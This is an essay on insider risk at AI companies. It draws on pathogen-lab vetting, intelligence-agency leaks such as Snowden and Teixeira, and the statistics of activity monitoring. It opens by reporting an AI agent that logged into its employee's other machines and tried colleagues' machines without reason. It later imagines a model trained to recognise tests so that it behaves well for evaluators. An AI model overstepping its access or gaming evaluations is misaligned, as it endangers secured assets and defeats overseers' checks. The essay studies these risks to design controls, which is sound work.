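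One of the misses shows why an agent's permissions matter as much as its training. After noticing that a computing resource had disappeared, the agent began logging in to other live machines belonging to the employee it worked for. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, but failed. It had no good reason to do either. The logins most likely succeeded only where the employee had access rights. "Low severity" is a fair description when the machines hold ordinary work, but if that employee had held an open approval for a machine with the weights on it, the agent could have reached the weights in the same way.

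Barrett and colleagues recommend against giving tools implicit authority, and their argument is stronger for a tool that chooses its own actions, such as an AI agent. An agent should have its own identity, linked in the records to the person who started it. It should have only the access that the task needs and that person already has, and this access should end with the task. A colleague's approval of a person should not extend to that person's agents, because the colleague assessed only the person. Agents should have no emergency access.

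If a researcher and their agent share an identity, investigators can't tell which of them read a file, and a dishonest researcher can blame the agent. An agent may also open thousands of files in an hour, which either sets off constant alarms on the researcher's account or leads the monitoring software to treat such bursts as normal for that person.

Separate identities must not multiply a researcher's export quota, so an agent's exports should count against its owner's.

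Agents also produce more requests. If each of the 60 researchers runs five agents, and each agent makes three requests a week, that adds 900 requests a week. Even if templates cover 80 percent of them, a person would still have to review 180, as many as the researchers made before there were templates. An agent that is refused access overnight will also have to wait until someone is available.

A person should be the second approver for any request that opens the weights. If an AI agent makes the request, that person should not be the researcher who started it. Companies will be tempted to use an AI model as the second approver, and Anthropic was already using Claude in 2025 to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A model could usefully check whether a request matches its project and flag the ones that don't. But if the requesting agent and the approving model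 are copies of the same system, they may share the same faults, so the approval may not be an independent check.

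## Vetting people: what pathogen laboratories learned

Besides having approvers judge requests, a company can vet people before it lets them make any. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have done this for more than twenty years, because the people best able to study a pathogen are also best able to misuse it.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. At least 22 people fell ill, and five of them died. Ten thousand more took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail centre in New Jersey did not reopen until March 2005.

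The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores called RMR-1029, which he had created and kept. Shortly before each mailing, he had worked alone at night in the laboratory that held the flask, and he couldn't give a good reason. Investigators thought he wanted to save his vaccine programme, which was failing before the attacks and revived after them. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

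Investigators had first suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who once had almost unrestricted access to the same strain of anthrax. Early on, they assumed that anyone allowed into the institute's containment laboratories could have taken it. They ruled Hatfill out after tracing the spores to the flask, because he had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept it. Narrow access can therefore also benefit researchers who resent it, by clearing them of suspicion.

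The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Department of Justice had stated. The FBI had looked for four mutations found in the spores from the letters. According to CIDRAP's *NRC*, eight of 947 laboratory samples carried all four. Seven reportedly came from the flask, and the eighth came from a laboratory whose stock reportedly came from it. But some of the mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

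The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the sender needed, which weakens the argument that very few people could have made the powder. They took no position on Ivins's guilt. The FBI replied that it had based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole.

The Army's vetting of Ivins was thin, though he is often described as a vetted scientist. The Army told CBS News that it granted his security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. A panel of mostly psychiatrists later studied his records with a judge's permission. It found that he had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army hired him in 1980 and should not have qualified for a secret-level clearance, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) reported that the disqualifying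 information was in his medical record for anyone who pursued it.

The panel was reading the file of a man whom the FBI had already named, which makes warning signs much easier to see. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) adds that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists. The panel's findings therefore support following up warning signs in someone's record, but not screening applicants for a dangerous personality type.

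### Registration, FBI checks and Tier 1

Before 2001, American rules on dangerous pathogens mainly covered shipping them between laboratories. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use, and restricted who could have access. The Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run jointly, applies them to a list of pathogens and toxins called select agents. An institution that wants to work with one goes through these steps:

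1. **Registration.** The institution lists the agents, the people who will have access, the rooms and the work it plans. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the institution must typically renew every three years.
2. **FBI check.** Each person gives fingerprints and answers questions about matters such as criminal history and drug use. The FBI compares the answers with criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law disqualifies, among others, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison and unlawful users of controlled drugs.
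3. **Suitability check.** Since the rules changed in 2012, institutions with the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, must also assess whether each person is suitable before granting access. The institution designs this assessment itself, and it can include references, work history and an interview.
4. **Continuing assessment.** For Tier 1 agents, the institution must keep assessing people after it has let them in. Staff need a way to report problems of their own or a colleague's, and training in how to use it.
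5. **Inspection.** Officials make announced and unannounced visits, and institutions must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

*Select Agent Program* gives the criteria for the original thirteen Tier 1 agents: whether an agent could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, whether it spreads between people, how small a dose can infect someone, and whether anyone has tried to turn it into a weapon. Tier 1 includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

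The FBI check covers a short list of recorded facts. A mental illness disqualifies someone only after a formal ruling or a commitment to an institution, so a diagnosis or prescription isn't enough. A news report reposted by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school, said that Ivins had prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs between 2000 and 2006. Although the check had been compulsory for several years, he kept his access to anthrax until November 2007, when the FBI raided his house.

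Monitoring people between renewals matters more than how often their checks are renewed. With renewal checks alone, a disqualifying event that is equally likely at any time goes unnoticed for half the renewal interval on average, which is 30 months under the five-year checks in force in 2009 and 18 months under today's three-year checks. By 2009 the FBI was already comparing names with some databases about every six months, which cuts the average to three months, and it received automatic notice of arrests. But databases don't record a colleague's growing resentment or sudden wealth, which only the people working nearby are likely to notice.

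The program also requires advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. It received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. That year it also approved 960 changes to institutions' registrations, 794 of which added, altered or removed a research objective. An AI company that ties a person's clearance to a detailed research plan should expect similar paperwork, because research plans change often. It would do better to clear the person for a level of access and use the approval templates described earlier for individual experiments.

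### The case against the military's model

The FBI's announcement about Ivins in 2008 led to calls for much stricter vetting, such as the personnel reliability programmes used for nuclear and chemical weapons work. These can include background investigations, medical and psychological examinations, polygraph tests, drug tests, credit checks and constant supervision. Some government laboratories already used them for staff who worked with pathogens.

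The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory board, opposed requiring such a programme nationwide. Its *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify people who pose a threat. The board expected the tests to do real damage, because talented young researchers could choose a field with fewer rules and some work might move abroad. It also warned that cutting the remaining researchers off from other scientists could increase the risk from insiders. The people it consulted often named engaged leadership as the best defence.

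NSABB also argued that institutions already screened people well, since fewer than one percent of applicants failed the FBI check. This is weak evidence, because a check that looks for so few things would pass nearly everyone even if institutions did no screening. The anthrax case had prompted the question, but NSABB gave its advice without a briefing on what the investigation revealed about personnel reliability.

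The National Research Council (2009) separately reached similar conclusions. It wanted to keep the FBI check but found no test that could screen out every potential terrorist. Dangerous applicants are so rare that a stricter test would mostly reject more innocent people. The council put more weight on what happens after hiring, because research on many kinds of insiders showed that warning signs often appear before insiders do harm and that untrained colleagues tend to miss them. It recommended confidential ways to report concerns and help for employees in difficulty.

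The Council criticised the appeals process most sharply. Disqualification was automatic and permanent, however long ago the offence, and a person could appeal only by showing a factual error. For ordinary federal security clearances, officials can consider how much time has passed and whether the person has changed, and the Council recommended the same for pathogen research.

Both bodies wanted the list shortened or divided by risk, so that strict rules applied only where they were worth the trouble. A government working group wanted stricter screening, with FBI checks every three years that included some indicators of mental health. The 2012 rules fell between these positions. Everyone still goes through the FBI check, but only people with access to Tier 1 agents must also have their suitability assessed by their own institution. This division of labour is sensible because laboratories can't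 search the records the FBI can, but they can notice behaviour that was never recorded.

### What the rules cost research

*Pathogen Security* describes an early warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the new rules might hinder work on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable. Dias and colleagues tested for such effects in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, tracking the number of papers, who wrote them and which institutions worked together. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

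After 2002, the field had more papers, authors and newcomers, and more institutions collaborated. But authors also came and went faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The largest effect was on efficiency, with the research funding cost per paper rising roughly two- to fivefold.

The rules probably did not cause all of that increase. Funding for biodefence surged after the letters, and new money often pays for buildings, equipment and inexperienced teams before it produces papers. If funding rises fivefold while the number of papers doubles, the cost per paper is 2.5 times as high even if the rules cost nothing. The laws also introduced physical security, inventories and record-keeping together with the personnel checks, so the cost of vetting alone can't be separated out. In these figures, though, the number of papers rose while the work became much less efficient.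 An AI company could measure the effect of vetting better by introducing it in some teams a few months before others and comparing how many experiments each team completes per working month.

### The programme in recent years

In September 2009, the Federal Select Agent Program had 388 registered institutions and 13,609 people approved for access. In its report on 2024, it counted 230 institutions and 8,902 people. The rules may have led some to leave, but research priorities and the list of agents also changed, and the three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

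The program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and the FBI check disqualified 18 people. Seven of them were in the United States unlawfully, and six had serious convictions. Four people appealed and none succeeded, which could mean that the records were accurate or that the grounds for appeal were too narrow.

Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses that year. One institution later recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases involved record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The absence of reported thefts is only partly reassuring, because an inventory check would not reveal that someone had taken a trace of a culture and grown more elsewhere.

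According to its published figures, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 working days. Laboratories can correct faults sooner when they receive reports promptly, and an AI company could set a similar deadline for reporting the results of its access reviews.

The top tier has not stayed small, and in 2024, 119 of the 230 institutions (52 percent) had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. Agencies have also been slow to remove agents from the wider list. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and took three species of *Brucella* off the list, effective January 2025. Those three had been the agents most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the program's lead agency for most institutions. NSABB had asked for a shorter or tiered list almost sixteen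 years earlier. AI models lose their sensitivity much faster than bacteria do, so a company should give each model's tier an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping the model in that tier.

### How weights differ from pathogens

Biologists who study how a virus infects cells need the virus itself, and whoever grows it could take some home, so a pathogen laboratory has to vet nearly everyone who does the work. An AI company can reduce the number of people it has to trust with a copy of a model's weights, because most AI researchers can work through an interface that never gives them one.

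Nevo's illustrative figures show how much this matters. Suppose 300 people can copy the weights, each is 98 percent reliable, and vetting would halve each person's chance of leaking them. The halving is only an assumption, because nobody has measured how much vetting reduces that chance.

| People who can copy the weights | Chance of no leak without vetting | Chance of no leak with vetting |
|---|---|---|
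| 300 | 0.2 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 55 percent | 74 percent |

Cutting the number of people with access from 300 to 30 reduces insider risk far more than vetting all 300. Vetting the remaining 30 is still useful, and the company can do it properly because there are so few.

A thief can copy model weights without anything going missing, and can do much the same with bacteria by taking a small sample and growing more. If the spores in the anthrax letters did come from Ivins's flask, somebody had used a little of its contents this way. Because bacteria multiply, the National Research Council advised in 2009 against counting vials, which it said gave a false sense of security. It recommended recording who had access to each agent, when and for what purpose. AI companies can keep better records of access than laboratories, because a computer can log every time somebody reads a file, while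 a freezer doesn't record what a person took from it.

The remaining difference is an argument for stricter vetting at AI companies. NSABB pointed out that most select agents also occur in nature, so perfect laboratory security would remove only part of the danger. An unreleased model has no natural source, and until a rival builds something equivalent, only the company and its partners have copies. In this respect the weights are more like the nuclear material for which governments designed reliability programmes. NSABB's first objection, that many pathogens are available elsewhere, is therefore much weaker for AI, but its objection that the tests don't work is just as strong.

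### Choices for an AI company

A company could use three tiers, based on what a person could take or change without anyone being able to undo it.

| Access | Before access | Afterwards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments through an interface, with small results | The company's normal hiring checks | Logs and export quotas | Manager |
| Customer conversations, bulk activations, or queries to models without safety training | Records check and a declaration of outside work and funding | Declaration every year, records check every three years | Security officer |
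| Copies of weights, or changes to the interface's own security | The same checks, plus references and an interview about suitability | Yearly interview, and reporting by the person and their colleagues | Panel including a researcher from another team |

These tiers should apply to everyone with the relevant access, whatever their job. The people cleared for select agents in 2009 included scientists, maintenance staff and animal carers. At an AI company, the top tier would include the engineers who run the storage systems and perhaps a cloud provider's staff. Vetting only the interpretability team would annoy those researchers and leave system administrators unchecked.

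The company should track the share of its staff cleared for the top tier. If that share keeps growing, managers may be requesting clearance for people who might need the weights one day, or the interface may be too limited for ordinary research. Clearance should make someone eligible to request access, but it should never replace the time limits and second approver. Otherwise, an employee who passed an interview three years ago has standing access to the company's most valuable files.

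Managers shouldn't decide top-tier cases alone, because they want their new researcher to start work and might also prefer to keep out somebody who criticises the company's safety record. This second risk hardly arises in a microbiology laboratory, but many AI safety researchers hold strong views about whether their employers are going too fast. Recruiters exploit such views, as Nevo described, but an employee who argues for slowing down has not shown a willingness to steal. The criteria should therefore concern conduct, such as lying on a declaration, hiding a second job or repeatedly bypassing controls. The researcher on the panel can object if other members start to hold a colleague's opinions against them.

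A private company can't search the FBI's terrorism and intelligence databases, so its records check will be weaker than the one for pathogens. Psychological tests are a poor way to make up for this, because neither of the 2009 reports found them reliable enough to screen out dangerous people. If employees learn that they can lose their clearance for seeing a psychiatrist, some will avoid treatment, and the company will have less information about them. An independent clinician can assess someone whose behaviour has caused concern and tell the company only whether the person should have access for now.

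Anyone the panel turns down should get a written reason and a chance to correct the facts or explain the circumstances. Someone who wasn't involved in the decision should hear any appeal within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. The company may have to withhold details that would identify a colleague who reported a concern. Meanwhile, the person can usually continue working through the interface. This is an advantage over biology, where a scientist who fails the FBI check can't work with the agent at all. It also makes it easier for the panel to refuse doubtful cases, because a refusal doesn't end the person's career.

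The pathogen rules exclude citizens of countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Most other foreign researchers lawfully in the country go through the same check as Americans, and NSABB wanted the check to stay quick so that it would not hinder their recruitment. An AI company would gain little by copying the nationality rule. China and Saudi Arabia are not on the list, so the rule would not have excluded Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged in the OpenAI recording case. A company that excluded all Chinese citizens would lose many good researchers and would still face the risk of an American who needs money. It could also break US employment law, unless export controls or a government contract required the exclusion.

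It is better to ask everyone in the upper tiers about outside jobs, foreign funding and unexpected approaches from recruiters, and to check some of the answers. A false yearly declaration from Ding would have given Google grounds to act as soon as it learned of his job offer or his own company, though having to make one would not have made him honest about them. The declaration should also ask about pressure on relatives abroad, and the company should promise that no one will be dismissed just for reporting it. Employees who expect to be dismissed for reporting a threat have a strong reason to keep it secret, which helps the person making the threat.

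## Need-to-know rules and monitoring: what intelligence agencies learned

Even people who pass a vetting interview shouldn't see everything, so American intelligence agencies limit their access with need-to-know rules and monitor them for misuse of what they can see. Since 2001 the agencies have loosened the need-to-know rules, tightened them again, and then discovered that some staff were ignoring them. Each change followed a public failure, so official reports explain the reasons in unusual detail.

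### The case for sharing

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had held useful information without passing it on. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, the information went only to people in a restricted channel, or someone asked for it and the rules prevented an answer.

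The Commission blamed the need-to-know rule. Requiring people to show a need before they see information works only if someone can predict who will need it. An analyst who doesn't know that a report exists can't make a case for reading it. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

The Commission proposed separating a report's content from how the agency obtained it. The author would first write the most shareable version that was still meaningful, and as many people as possible would receive it. Anyone who needed more detail could request it. Requests would be granted or refused under the network's rules, and each would leave an audit trail. Agencies would keep their own databases, but staff at other agencies could search them.

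Intelligence Community Directive 501 put similar ideas into practice. It separates discovering that information exists from retrieving it. According to *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, agencies have a "responsibility to provide", and their staff have a responsibility to look for and request information that could help their work. Agencies could still refuse requests, so the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set up a procedure for settling disputes between requesters and the agencies holding the information. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) describes this procedure.

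### Manning and Snowden

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents. Manning was authorised to use the networks that held them but had no work-related reason to collect most of them. The government created the National Insider Threat Task Force in response to the WikiLeaks release, according to the task force.

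President Obama established the interagency Insider Threat Task Force in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587*. The order opened by affirming that classified information must still reach authorised users immediately, but it also required every agency with a classified network to run an insider-threat programme, assess itself each year and put one senior official in charge of both sharing and safeguarding. The task force had a year to write binding minimum standards for the programmes, which were to include user audits and monitoring.

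When the Commission proposed wider information sharing in 2004, it included audit trails in the proposal. The government didn't order auditing across all agencies until seven years later, after a leak. An AI company that gives staff a tool for searching all its internal documents can avoid this mistake by logging searches from the first day.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator at the NSA, revealed secret surveillance programmes to journalists. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the network, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors. Even if each had only a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that none of the 1,000 would leak would be 37 percent. With 100 administrators it would be 90 percent.

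Alexander proposed that the NSA consider employing fewer administrators and let staff with top-secret clearance open classified documents only in pairs, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013). The pairing requirement became known as the two-person rule, a form of the two-party authorization described earlier.

The NSA then drew up 40 measures to control privileged access. The Pentagon's inspector general audited seven of them in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The NSA had fully or partly implemented four of the seven, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). Federal Times reported that the auditors concluded the effort "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing insider risk, and that its failures included not reducing the number of privileged users.

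Three years after one of its worst leaks, the agency had not managed to cut the number of people with the most access, despite having ample money and strong reasons to do so. Administrators' access is hard to remove because somebody has to keep the machines running. An AI company will find it easier to build a remote research interface before hundreds of people depend on direct access to the weights than to withdraw that access afterwards.

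### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job gave him access to a top-secret network, which also let him read the intelligence stored there. The FBI assessed that he began posting secrets to an online chat group as early as February 2022, at first as rewritten text and from about January 2023 as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

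His colleagues had noticed him well before that. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was reading intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop, and wrote a memo. Nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it |
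| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was reading intelligence again | Wrote a third memo, then gave security officials a much milder account without the memos |

Three people knew they had a duty to report these incidents and deliberately didn't. Members of the unit who knew most about Teixeira's behaviour feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that a full report from any of the three could have shortened the leaks by several months.

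Some of the others misunderstood the rules. They believed that a clearance and a working login gave them permission to read anything they could find, although a technician can maintain a network without reading the intelligence on it. The unit added to the confusion by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would see why their work mattered. After that, a colleague who saw Teixeira reading intelligence couldn't easily say that he had no need to read it. Some staff also thought that telling a supervisor counted as reporting, partly because the written guidance was inconsistent.

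Physical and technical controls were weak too. On quiet night shifts, a crew of three had the secure area to themselves, and one could work alone for hours. Nothing controlled what they printed. Teixeira's background check found some negative information, but the agency that granted his clearance did not share it with his unit. CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* that the Air National Guard later took action against 15 people.

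An interpretability researcher's login may, like Teixeira's, open more than the job requires. Besides activations on a shared server, it might give access to other teams' saved prompts, training notes or results. If the company wants a need-to-know rule to apply there, it has to enforce it in the software, because colleagues will assume that whatever the login opens is allowed.

### An arrest in the Insider Threat Division

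Nathan Laatsch worked in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US military. His job included monitoring the agency's systems for people who misused secrets. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that somebody had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government by email, and it traced the offer to Laatsch. According to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia), the email said that he did not share the values of the administration then in office.

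An FBI agent posed as an official of the foreign government. Over about three days, Laatsch copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the notes out. He then typed them up and left them on a memory stick in a park. Later in May he did this again, hiding folded pages in his clothes, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May. Laatsch had asked for citizenship and said he didn't need money. No foreign government received the material. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a court will sentence him in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

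Software that monitors file transfers cannot detect someone copying information by hand. Model weights are too long to copy this way, since a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, but a training recipe may fit on a few pages.

Laatsch also knew more than most employees about what his agency looked for. Staff who run monitoring should therefore be in the top vetting tier, and someone outside their team should review how they use the system.

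### Project compartments at AI companies

OpenAI has adopted its own version of compartments, which its staff reportedly call "information tenting". Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that staff working on the reasoning model o1, codenamed "Strawberry" during development, could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless somebody had approved an internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) said the company sped up these changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers.

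OpenAI staff told Reuters in 2026 about a shared code repository, which suggests that compartments coexisted with much looser access to code. An employee who couldn't discuss a project with some colleagues may still have been able to read parts of its code.

The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which was responsible for keeping model weights and other secrets inside the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports that OpenAI confirmed the change and said it needed to prepare for a wider range of threats as it grew. Reorganising a team isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. But compartments only limit what a dishonest employee can reach, so a company still needs people to investigate when someone accesses more than they should.

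Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to Constantin, the company's stock-market filing warns that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. Checks at hiring can't detect pressure that starts later.

### What safety teams lose

Compartments slow ordinary work, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting had frustrated some of OpenAI's teams. Compartments do more harm to safety work, which often depends on combining facts from several teams. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* called details of safety procedures "very siloed" and said they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promise or who was working on it. This is one anonymous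 account, but the problem it describes is a predictable result of need-to-know rules.

A training team might find that a new batch of data has taught a model to recognise tests, while evaluators in another compartment see the model behave well and report that it is safe. Neither team would have broken a rule or made a mistake in its own work. To find out, the evaluators would have had to ask about the data, as other agencies would have had to ask the NSA about al Hazmi, and the evaluators had no reason to ask.

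The number of such gaps grows quickly with the number of compartments. Eight secret projects make 28 possible pairs. If the company briefs each of ten safety researchers on two projects, each researcher covers one pair, so at least 18 pairs have nobody who could notice that a finding in one project explains a problem in the other. A researcher who knows three projects covers three pairs, so ten such researchers could cover nearly all 28 with only ten more briefings in total.

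The Commission's proposal to separate information from its source suits AI companies. The training team could report in a short internal note that the model recognises tests in a particular format, without revealing the make-up of the training data. The evaluators would then know to change the format of their tests. If they needed to see the data, they could ask, and the team would have to explain a refusal.

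Findings too sensitive even for a short note could be listed in a catalogue of what exists and who holds it, as Directive 501 suggests. A safety researcher could search the catalogue, request a finding and appeal if the holder refused. Appeals need a deadline of perhaps a week, because a warning that arrives after the model's release is of little use. Entries need careful wording, since a title such as "side effects of the new memory method" reveals that a new memory method exists.

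Every employee should be able to read a list of the company's safety commitments, with the person responsible for each and its current status. The list contains hardly any technical secrets, and if everyone can read it, somebody will notice when a promised test has no one responsible for it.

### How activity monitoring works

Monitoring begins with logs. Whenever somebody logs in, opens a file, queries a model or sends data out, a computer records who did it, when, and which system, file, model or data was involved. Software turns these records into daily figures for each person, such as gigabytes read or the number of models used, and compares them with that person's normal range, or baseline.

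A simple method subtracts the person's average from the day's figure and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies. If an engineer reads 2 gigabytes on an average day with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5-gigabyte day scores (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6. A company that sets its threshold at a score of 4 would get an alert on any day when the engineer read more than 4 gigabytes. An analyst then checks for an innocent explanation. The company can also add fixed rules, such as an alert whenever anyone tries to read weights without approval.

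The method suits people with regular routines, which few researchers have. A researcher may spend a month fitting small probes, then read 16 terabytes of activations in a week to train a sparse autoencoder. Researchers also constantly run new code, switch between models, and work at night before deadlines. Red-teamers ask models for help with weapons or for ways to escape a sandbox, much as an attacker would.

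If the software adapts to this behaviour, it can become useless. For a researcher who averages 2 terabytes a day with a standard deviation of 4, a threshold set four standard deviations above the mean rises to 18 terabytes. Copying a one-terabyte model would not come close to triggering an alert.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms when very few people are malicious. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of them malicious, and its software flags 90 percent of malicious people and 1 percent of innocent ones each month. It should produce 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alerts and 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false ones a month, so about one alert in 12 is correct.

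Now suppose 500 of the staff are researchers whose unusual work triggers false alarms at a monthly rate of 10 percent. They produce 50 false alarms a month and everybody else produces 15, so only about one alert in 37 is correct. Researchers are a quarter of the staff but account for more than three-quarters of the false alarms.

| Arrangement | Correct alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share that are right |
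|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 1 percent for everyone | 1.8 | 20 | 1 in 12 |
| Researchers at 10 percent | 1.8 | 65 | 1 in 37 |
| Researchers at 10 percent, detection raised to 99 percent | 2.0 | 65 | 1 in 34 |
| Researchers cut to 2 percent | 1.8 | 25 | 1 in 15 |

Better detection (third row) hardly raises the share of alerts worth pursuing, while fewer false alarms among researchers (fourth row) more than double it. The rates are illustrative, and the assumed number of malicious employees, two, may be too high. With only one, the share in the second row would fall to about one in 73.

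If each month's result is independent, an innocent researcher with a 10 percent monthly chance of an alert has a 72 percent chance of at least one in a year, compared with 11 percent for other staff. So a company that treated every alert as an accusation would accuse most of its researchers within a year.

### The polygraph calculation

US agencies screen employees with polygraphs, which record physical signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results of screening 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, which was higher than the research justified.

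If the examiners set the test to catch about 80 percent of spies, eight of the ten spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. Only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With a stricter threshold for failing, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The Council found both outcomes unacceptable and concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

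It did think polygraph tests might deter some people and prompt others to confess, mainly because they believe the tests work. But officials who share that belief may neglect other precautions, and agencies may lose skilled people who fail the test or fear they will. The Department of Energy later narrowed its testing programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations but doesn't make the test more accurate.

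The Council compared this with medicine, where doctors sometimes screen with an imperfect test because a better one can check the positive results. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. The Council recommended that agencies that use the polygraph anyway treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee.

Activity monitoring is more promising because an analyst can check each alert by looking at what the person read, whether their project called for it and where the data went. If a half-hour check clears nine in ten false alarms and wrongly clears one in ten real cases, the 65 false alerts and 1.8 correct ones in the example with 500 researchers fall to 6.5 and 1.6. About one in five of the remaining alerts is then correct. The checks take about 33 hours a month, much less than one analyst works.

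### Fewer false alarms from researchers

Comparing people with others in the same role can reduce false alarms. If Teixeira read intelligence for months, software that used his own history as a baseline would have come to treat this as normal. Software that compared him with other technicians might have flagged him, because maintaining the network didn't require reading its contents. The case supports role-based baselines only indirectly, since colleagues, not software, noticed the mismatch. For interpretability work, "researcher" is too broad a role. Researchers who train autoencoders should have a separate baseline from those who fit probes.

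Researchers can also declare large experiments in advance. The declaration would name the model, layers, dates and expected volume, most of which are already in the access request. If a researcher declares 16 terabytes of reading inside the protected network over five days, the software ignores the reading but still raises an alert if two gigabytes leave the network. A thief could declare a fake experiment as cover, so a declaration should explain activity inside the network but never raise anyone's export limit.

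Some alerts will need a reviewer who understands the research. A security analyst may not know whether it is odd to compute gradients at every layer, while another interpretability researcher can tell quickly. But the reviewer shouldn't come from the same team. Teixeira's colleagues knew his behaviour was wrong but played it down. A researcher from another team could judge whether the work makes sense, and a security officer could decide whether to close the alert.

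An AI model could do the first check of every alert, much as OpenAI's monitor follows an agent's whole session. It could read the declaration and the code and give the analyst a short explanation. But the model would need access to every team's activity, including that of teams in separate compartments. The people who run it could learn more about the company's secrets than almost anyone else, so they need the same controls as people who can copy the weights.

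### Limits on monitoring data

Executive Order 13587 forbids insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. AI companies need a similar rule, because the same logs that reveal a theft can show which employee contacted a regulator. Companies should also keep monitoring data away from managers who assess performance, because a researcher who thinks a manager is counting failed experiments will run fewer experiments or run them somewhere without logs.

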